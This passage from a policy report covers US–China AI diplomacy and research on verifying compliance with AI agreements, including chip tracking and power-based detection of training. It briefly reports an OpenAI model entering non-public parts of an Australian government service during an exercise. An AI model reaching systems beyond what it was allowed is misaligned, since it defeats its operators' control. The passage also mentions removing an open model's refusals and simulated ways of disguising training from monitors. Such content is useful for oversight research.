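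The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are the closest model for the AI channel. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often cite them as a precedent, but warns of their limitations. Each government staffs an office around the clock, and the offices exchange notices in agreed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a strategic missile. Most of the traffic is routine, which is useful because the staff then know that the equipment works, whom they are writing to and what a normal message looks like.

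The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to send Moscow a warning about Russian interference in the American election. The warning was delivered promptly, but by then Russian hackers had stolen thousands of Democratic Party emails, which were already public.

China has a poor record with such lines. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Experts still doubt the current military line would work in a fast-moving crisis, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm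 over nuclear escalation*. One reason may be that Chinese officials have little authority to speak before their leaders decide what to say.

A warning has to pass through more people on an AI channel than on a nuclear one, because the first person to notice a problem usually works for a company. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank, an official in Washington would have to judge the developer's report serious enough to pass on. Someone on duty in Beijing would then have to receive the message and get it to the bank's investigators before anyone ordered retaliation.

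OpenAI publicly explained the break-in at Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Governments using a hotline could not have recognised OpenAI's models sooner than the company did, so a hotline depends on domestic rules that require developers to report incidents quickly.

According to EconoTimes, neither government had said by 17 November who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The outlet cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria a technical accident could still look like an attack. Public accounts of the talks don't mention anyone using the channel, and in November Bessent described it as something the two countries were still setting up.

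American descriptions of its scope have also varied. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents related to national security. The September fact sheet covers "SI incidents" of any kind, and Bessent's November speech referred to serious incidents involving a country's own models. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the fact sheet's wording would cover the incident, but officials could argue for days about whether it was serious or related to national security.

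The phrase "its own models" is even harder to interpret when the model is open-weight. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its refusals and uses it to attack an American port, the developer may know nothing about it. American officials would probably still want Beijing's help, but Beijing could reply that the incident was not its responsibility.

### What a warning can do about spread

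By the time there is an incident to report, someone usually already has the capability. A warning can still limit the damage, but how much depends on how the capability spread.

It would help most with misuse of paid access. If Chinese police found a gang using accounts with an American company to attack hospitals, they could pass on the account details and the company could shut the accounts within hours. Both governments would gain from such help without having to reveal much about their own abilities.

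Thefts are more awkward to report. If a gang stole a model's weights, one government could ask the other to look for copies on servers in its territory. But an American company would often suspect Chinese intelligence, and few American officials would report a theft to the suspected thief. Beijing would also learn from the report which model was worth stealing and that someone had found a way to steal it.

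After an open release, a government could warn that the model was more dangerous than its developer had realised. The warning would not recall existing copies, but software makers could hurry to fix the flaws the model exploits.

A notice sent before publication would be more valuable. The missile agreement of 1988 is a precedent, because it covers planned launches as well as accidents. A similar rule for AI might require each government to tell the other some weeks before a company publishes the weights of a model that passes an agreed test for hacking ability. The rule would restrict China's open-model companies less than a limit would, because they could still release their models, and it would give defenders time to prepare. The automatic licences in China's draft export rules could supply the information. The September texts do not provide for such notices, which would go well beyond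 a channel for incidents.

The channel can do little about distillation or independent development, since neither need cause any incident at all.

### Guardrails and the pace of development

Trump's public statements make it hard to tell how much further he would go. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his first working session with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Roytburg notes that within hours Xi stood beside Trump and spoke of a responsibility to manage AI.

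At the APEC summit in November, Trump again opposed global regulation and said the United States would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. But on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. It calls the announcement a new move, though Trump had already talked of guardrails on the way home from Beijing in May. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

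Most of these remarks are consistent if Trump objects to rules written by the United Nations but will consider a deal he makes himself with Xi, a position that would suit US–China talks reasonably well. The exception is the September post, which ruled out any change a day before the White House announced the dialogue and the channel. His officials seem to have more room to negotiate than his posts suggest, but a promise of "guardrails" with no content cannot yet be placed in the order of constraint.

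Leading American companies asked for much more. On 23 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that "no nation can manage this alone". He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. According to Roytburg, both companies also favour a coordinated pace for the most advanced models, and he points out that well-funded companies could comply with such a regime most easily.

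Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, which Amodei put last. This is easier because an alert system needs no inspectors and neither side has to give up any capability. Amodei's order started with the spread of biological weapons.

Slowing AI development should also delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, since an ability that arrives later at the frontier should also reach criminals later.

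Beijing is wary of slowing AI development because it suspects that Washington could use the idea to hamper China's progress, according to Tom's Hardware. The suspicion has some basis, because if both countries slowed by the same amount today, the United States would keep its lead for longer. If only American companies slowed, China would catch up, which Washington will not accept. Bessent told CNBC that "we must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier.

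Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they will have tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to discuss, so AI may get little time, but the Shenzhen understanding would not need much. The two governments could put the same sentence about military AI into their separate accounts, as they did for nuclear weapons at Lima. They could also name an office in each capital to answer the incident channel without holding a summit.

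## 2025 and 2026: the United Nations, summits and other governments

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of the places where anyone could train a new frontier model. But other countries make essential chip machinery and host data centres that Chinese companies rent, and the French company Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models. Since 2025 these governments have discussed AI in a growing number of forums, but seldom to keep dangerous models from spreading.

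### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue has only one session left, in New York in May 2027.

The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the scale of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger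 is clear.

The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. This is a sensible way to keep both the US and Chinese governments reading it, and negotiators could use a set of facts that neither government wrote. But the negotiators would still have to decide how capable a model must be before its developer should withhold it.

All 193 member states could take part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and said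 countries should be free to choose AI products without taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Neither speaker seems to have discussed restricting access to dangerous models.

*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a related summit that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Experts at a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. At the assembly in September, Trump rejected global control of AI.

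### New Delhi and Évian

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. Its declaration favoured secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary measures. It was the first summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. Both could easily endorse it because it did not call for either country to withhold anything.

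The summit's other result was that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. It signed the declaration on the last day, sooner than Bhandari had expected in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who runs the partnership, said at the ceremony that it would counter efforts to constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026).

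The G7, a group of rich democracies, met at Évian in France on 15–17 June, days after the US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the leaders. The leaders' firmest commitments on AI concerned children, and included age-appropriate chatbots and action against AI-generated abuse images. They also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. Their texts did not mention the G7's Hiroshima process, under which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks, even though ministers had updated it the month before.

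Someone at Évian also raised the idea of an American-led coalition to shape AI rules, according to Brookings. Such a coalition could coordinate what its members sell or share, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, since China is not in the G7.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its non-binding founding declaration, quoted in The Korea Times (2025), promises trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from minerals to finished systems. It also calls for less dependence on unreliable suppliers and for cooperation to protect sensitive technologies. By June 2026 about two dozen governments had joined, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, along with the EU.

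At a summit that month, 35 governments signed another statement on the opportunities of AI. Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but finds few tangible results, one of which is a pilot scheme in Panama to track and speed up shipments of AI goods. Bean thinks the tracking data could help enforce export controls on chips, which would make it relevant to the spread of AI capabilities.

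The group came closer to a rule on dangerous capabilities on 15 November, when the United States and nine other members (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) signed the San Francisco Declaration. All ten promised to protect "sensitive technologies" together. The definition, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), includes software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The stolen weights of a model that finds and exploits software flaws would fit this definition, and the signatories might argue that distillation does too.

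But the declaration does not require anyone to test a model, guard its weights to a particular standard or stop its release. Much depends on five proposed working groups, one of which would deal with AI security. The definition also fits publication poorly, because a company that releases its own model has not stolen anything, although the text also mentions technologies whose "misuse" could endanger the signatories. The EU did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, whose government licenses the world's most important chip-making machines.

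The declaration doesn't name China, but Chinese officials took it as aimed at them. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration coincided with the release of the American rule on rented chips and came four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so Chinese officials could easily see the two measures as one policy.

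### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China had by then launched its own group. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a year after China's premier proposed it. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists the members, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Twelve are in Asia and ten in Africa. None of the G7 countries joined. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, so joining one does not rule out joining the other.

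WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the agreement includes no rule on testing, selling or publishing a dangerous model. The next day Xi called for greater awareness of risks and for AI to stay under human control. He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

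Some experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as mostly optics, with no clear commitments and few African members. They were wrong about the membership, since more than a third of the founders are African, but their criticism of its commitments is fair so far. They also observed that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A rule against publishing powerful weights would therefore take away part of what WAICO's members hope to get from China, and Beijing would have to explain to them why it had agreed to such a rule with Washington.

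Pax Silica has a similar problem. According to Tanner and colleagues, many of its signatories want assurances that they will keep access to American frontier models after the June shut-off. Both groups attract members by offering them AI, so either is an awkward place to negotiate about withholding it.

### The network of safety institutes

Governments have done their most practical joint work on dangerous models through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a less prominent group connecting the public bodies that test advanced models. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other governments launched it in November 2024. China was not a founding member and did not join later. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

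In the first joint exercise, specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. They checked its general knowledge, how well it worked in different languages and whether it made up facts when summarising text. A second exercise compared the safety of models in ten languages. The third, in 2025, covered AI agents and included tests for fraud, hacking and leaks of private data.

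These exercises were mainly practice in measurement, and Llama's general knowledge is not dangerous. But testers learned how much a result can depend on details such as the wording of a question or the number of attempts the model gets. Two governments that agreed to limit models above some level of hacking ability would soon argue about such details. The American and British institutes came closer to the kind of testing a limit would require in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological and hacking abilities before release.

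The network can't test on China's behalf, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a threshold written entirely by others. In July 2026 a Chinese state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. The two projects could run some of the same tests on an open-weight model, which both can download, without revealing secrets to each other. This would be an easy way to find out whether American and Chinese testers get the same results.

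### Britain's plan for Manchester

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in December 2026. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that he wanted the group to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). He called Britain an honest broker, and his model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026).

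Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the proposed "Manchester Compact" would rest on four principles: humans should be able to control AI systems and intervene in them, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. Leaders would adopt the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the Miami summit in December.

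None of the four principles restricts the sale or publication of a dangerous model, but two of them would help with a limit on spread. The US–China incident channel depends on companies reporting accidents to their governments, and a rule against publishing models above a certain ability depends on someone independent measuring that ability.

An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, which forced some of its services offline, seems to have made the subject urgent for Burnham. He told the committee that the attackers appeared to have used AI, and that Britain had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also admitted that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before acting, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. An open model seven months behind the leaders would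 match today's best by the summer of 2027.

The plan is also hasty. Enikos, a Greek news site retelling a Politico article, reports that Burnham's team was still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them. A Labour MP complained that neither Washington nor Beijing knew what Britain wanted. Some officials describe a two-stage plan. The first stage would be technical standards, many already in draft, that companies would largely police themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist.

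The G20's record is only modestly encouraging. Its members adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents and found that none described AI as a race or a contest, though official communiqués are meant to be polite. The United States skipped the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and did not join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. That dispute was partly about the host, and Trump may treat Britain better. He is still unlikely to accept anything that looks like global regulation, so the self-policed standards have a better chance.

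### What other governments could withhold

Burnham can convene a meeting, but a government that controls something the leaders need has more influence. The main candidates are below.

| Government | What it has | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | New machines, parts and repairs |
| Japan | Other chip-making machines and chemicals | Sales to particular factories |
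| South Korea | Much of the memory that AI chips need | Supplies to particular chip makers |
| Taiwan | Factories that make most of the best AI chips | Production for particular customers |
| UAE, Qatar, Singapore, Malaysia | Data centres, and in some cases large investment funds | Computing time and money |
| EU, India, Brazil | Large markets | Permission to offer a model there |

Most of this influence is used against China. ASML has been unable to sell its best machines there since 2019, and the restrictions have covered some older types since October 2023, according to Asia Times. The Dutch government issues the licences, but it acted under American pressure. Using ASML against Washington would be much harder, since the company depends on American parts, including the light source in its best machines. South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, so they are unlikely to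 cut off American chip designers to win a promise about AI safety. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes what each member contributes to the American coalition, and for now these governments use their strengths mainly to support it.

Restricting sales of chipmaking machinery also works slowly. A chip factory that can't buy a new machine will make fewer good chips in a few years, but this won't affect a model already on the internet. Countries that host data centres can act faster. Malaysia could evict a tenant, whether Chinese or American, within days if it knew the tenant was training a dangerous model. But a gang that needs only a handful of chips to run a published model would be much harder to notice.

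A large market can impose conditions on both American and Chinese developers, and the EU already does. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and publishing the weights does not exempt the developer. The largest Chinese training runs use about twice that many operations. The EU has postponed other rules by 16 months, but those cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

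A developer can avoid the European rules by not releasing its model in Europe. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama models that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU, while much of the rest of the world could download them. European law can make a developer think harder before publishing a model, but it can't keep the model from a criminal in another country, or from one in Europe who ignores the licence.

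### Starting with two or starting with many

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that the other 191 UN members cannot stop the spread by agreeing among themselves if Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. Two governments can also usually agree faster than 193, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty began largely as the work of two governments. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with regular US–China meetings of technical experts and expand them into a wider network of regulators.

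When negotiations start with many governments, work continues even if the two leaders, the United States and China, fall out. The two held no official talks on AI between May 2024 and September 2026, but during that time the safety institutes ran their joint tests, the EU's rules for powerful models took effect and the UN panel produced its first report. A wider group could also deal with Mistral and with data centres in third countries, which a two-country deal would miss. Governments that had helped write a rule would also be less likely to see it as a way to preserve the leaders' advantage, a complaint that states without nuclear weapons still make about the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

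The forums that included both the United States and China have not produced a limit on the spread of dangerous capabilities. The texts from Bletchley and New Delhi did not commit either government to giving up anything it valued, and the UN's first Dialogue concentrated on sharing AI. The institutes have done more useful work with fewer members, but without China they cannot decide what Chinese companies publish. This is a reason to leave the limit to Washington and Beijing while others develop the tests and reporting rules it would need.

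The G20 would then be a reasonable place to widen an agreement. Besides the two leaders, it includes the EU, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, although Taiwan has no seat and China would not accept its having one. A former British negotiator told Politico that G20 officials' meetings in December or January and in March usually settle what a summit will try to agree on. Washington and Beijing therefore have until about March to agree on something Britain could try to widen, and they have not yet said who will answer their own incident channel.

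## 2023 to 2026: research on checking compliance

Washington and Beijing have agreed on so little partly because of doubt that either could tell whether the other was keeping its word. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Fox News shortly before Xi's visit in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted China with the Soviet Union, about which Ronald Reagan liked to say "trust, but verify".

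Responding to calls to slow AI development, Sacks argued in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that China would race ahead if American companies paused. In May he had been a little more hopeful about limiting misuse. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reported him saying that neither the United States nor China wanted "rogue actors" to use AI for dangerous purposes and that talks were worth exploring, though he expected limited results.

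A pause in AI development is among the hardest promises to check, because it covers almost everything a country's AI researchers do. Promises to limit the spread of capabilities vary widely in how hard they are to check, because they can cover anything from buildings full of chips to a model file that fits on a few disk drives.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and says that its owner uses them only to answer customers' questions. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would check four things: whether the chips did the declared work, whether the models they ran met the agreed rules (for example, by passing a safety test on biological weapons), whether the chips did anything else, and whether the country had other large data centres that it hadn't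 declared. A state that meant to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the whole system is only about as good as that check.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists. They conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, based on features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three are available now. Until researchers make substantial progress, a state could probably defeat the technical layers.

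The study covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, such as training a frontier model or serving it to millions of people. Copying or publishing a model's weights takes almost no computing power, so the best-developed research on verification does not cover the ways capabilities usually spread.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | State in late 2026 |
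|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Chips missing from a declared total | How much computing power a country has, and where | Private estimates exist; a shared register is only proposed |
| Location signals | Chips outside their permitted country | The chips' rough position | Available for some Nvidia chips |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared or altered equipment at a known site | Hardware, layout and perhaps trade secrets | Routine for nuclear and chemical plants; only proposed for AI |
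| Satellites | Large data centres | Only what is visible from above | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady consumers of power | Patterns of industrial activity | Records exist; sharing them is only proposed |
| Power sensors | Training at a site declared for other work | When and roughly how the chips are working | Prototypes on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
| Chip logs and network taps | Which programs ran | Code, data and weights, if the protection fails | Some components on sale; secure versions still to come |
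| Audits of training records | A false account of how a model was trained | The same | Small pilots of confidential testing; the rest only proposed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Whatever the staff disclose | Ready to use; no US–China arrangement |
| Intelligence gathering | Any violation, but unreliably | Whatever the agencies can find | In use |

### Counting and locating chips

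An inventory of advanced chips would start much as IAEA safeguards do. Each government would declare how many chips it had and where they were, and inspectors would compare the total with factory records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the checks in eight proposals for international agreements and consider an inventory feasible because so few companies are involved in making the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, using ASML's machines, and only three firms make the fast memory they need.

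Outsiders have already traced many AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is only 5 per cent of the total, but it would fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

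TSMC's records don't cover chips made in China's own factories, so a full count would need foreign inspectors in those factories. Beijing would have to let them into an industry that American export controls are meant to hold back.

Chips can also help show where they are. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it, which rules out Beijing.

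The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require a way to know where advanced chips are, through signals from the chips, inspections or sworn statements by companies. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will make certain cloud companies outside the United States use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the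 annual defence bill. The act is not yet law.

Location tracking shows where a chip is but not what it is doing, and Infobae notes that the bill would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Tracking would also help only the United States, which wants it to enforce its own export controls. Chinese officials have no reason to count it as part of an agreement unless they can examine the technology and receive similar information about American data centres.

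### Finding what a government leaves out

A dishonest government would leave its secret data centres off the inventory, but satellites can find the big ones without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. Smaller data centres use the same sort of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, so they are harder to identify.

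This limit is close to the size needed to train a frontier model. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 H100s would need about two months for a training run as large as China's biggest so far, and more than nine months for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Satellites can therefore find most places where someone could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but the small margin will shrink as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

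The estimate rests on a single open study with few small sites in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that no one can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state has worked to conceal. Electricity records would help, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night, and inspectors would need Chinese utilities to cooperate.

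For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for rogue data centres. Tracking works best if it starts before the chips leave the factory, but it cannot account for the millions of chips companies have already installed.

Spies can fill some of the gap, and so can the national technical means that the START treaties protected from interference, such as intercepting messages. But an agency that discovers a secret site may be unable to prove publicly that it exists without exposing its source. The US government had the same problem with the 2015 promise on cyber theft.

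### Seeing what known chips are doing

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras, but they could not tell what the chips were computing by looking at them. Most recent experiments try to work this out from how much electricity the chips use.

During AI training, chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together and less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Serving customers produces no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the cycle even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings by a meter on a whole facility's supply, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.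 The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

They also simulated eight attempts at disguise. The most successful escaped detection over a full day in at most 13 per cent of runs, and in small trials, training an equally good model this way took roughly two to four times as much computing power. These results are encouraging, but no one has yet tried the detection method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger false alarms.

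Experiments on real chips have used sensors much closer to the hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training from other AI work and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models new to their software.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach, also on one H200. He recorded the chip doing only permitted work, then had the monitor flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is very good for a single chip, but at the same rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would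 raise more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings. The method also depends on an honest initial recording. If that recording includes training, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. A meter measures energy, and the energy that a chip needs for each operation varies with the numbers it is handling and the way it stores them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work this uncertainty could cover. Let h be the share of a machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ the lowest and highest energy that one of its operations might need, and q the lowest energy that an undeclared operation might need. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the undeclared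 work that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

β = h × (r₂ − r₁) / q

If declared work fills half the machine and uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, and undeclared work needs at least 1 unit per operation, then β is 0.2. A fifth of the machine's capacity could be doing undeclared work, provided the machine has enough spare time for it.

Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case β of 1.16 on Nvidia's A100 chips, meaning that the meter could not rule out undeclared work larger than the machine's declared capacity. This is possible because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. If inspectors could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and measure its energy use, β fell as low as 0.059. A power meter could therefore support a rule against any training at a particular site, but a rule against training runs above a certain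 size would also need an audit.

In an audit, the developer would save its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would pick some stretches of training between saved copies at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether they got nearly the same weights. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. The audit would show whether the developer had trained the model as it claimed, but the records are the company's most valuable secrets, and no American company would hand them to Chinese inspectors.

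"Confidential computing", a security feature of some recent chips, might solve this. The developer and the inspectors both send encrypted material to a program that each has examined, and the program releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software. But they expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. The partners in the pilot were also not rivals.

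Chips built to run only approved system software could also keep signed logs of their work. These logs would give inspectors more detail than any other method. But Beijing would have to trust logs from chips designed by Nvidia, and Washington would have to trust logs from Huawei's. Separate devices that intercept the traffic between chips would reduce this problem, because experts from both countries could inspect them before installation.

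If doubt remained, inspectors could instead check that the chips were switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) includes this measure in its draft treaty. A shutdown is easy to check, but the owner loses the use of the chips.

### Witnesses

Defectors exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. An AI agreement could encourage people to report violations by offering them secure channels, rewards and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, usually 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

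A large training run needs many engineers, any of whom could be a witness, but a small project may involve only people who believe in it. Chinese law also makes it dangerous to give state secrets to foreigners, so Beijing would have to promise immunity for reports to inspectors, and engineers would have to believe the promise. Even then, the information could come years late, as it did with Biopreparat, while open models catch up with the leaders in months.

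### Restrictions on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines what is probably the hardest case to verify, a ban on certain AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Limiting only chips would not fully halt development, because better methods let developers do more with the chips they have.

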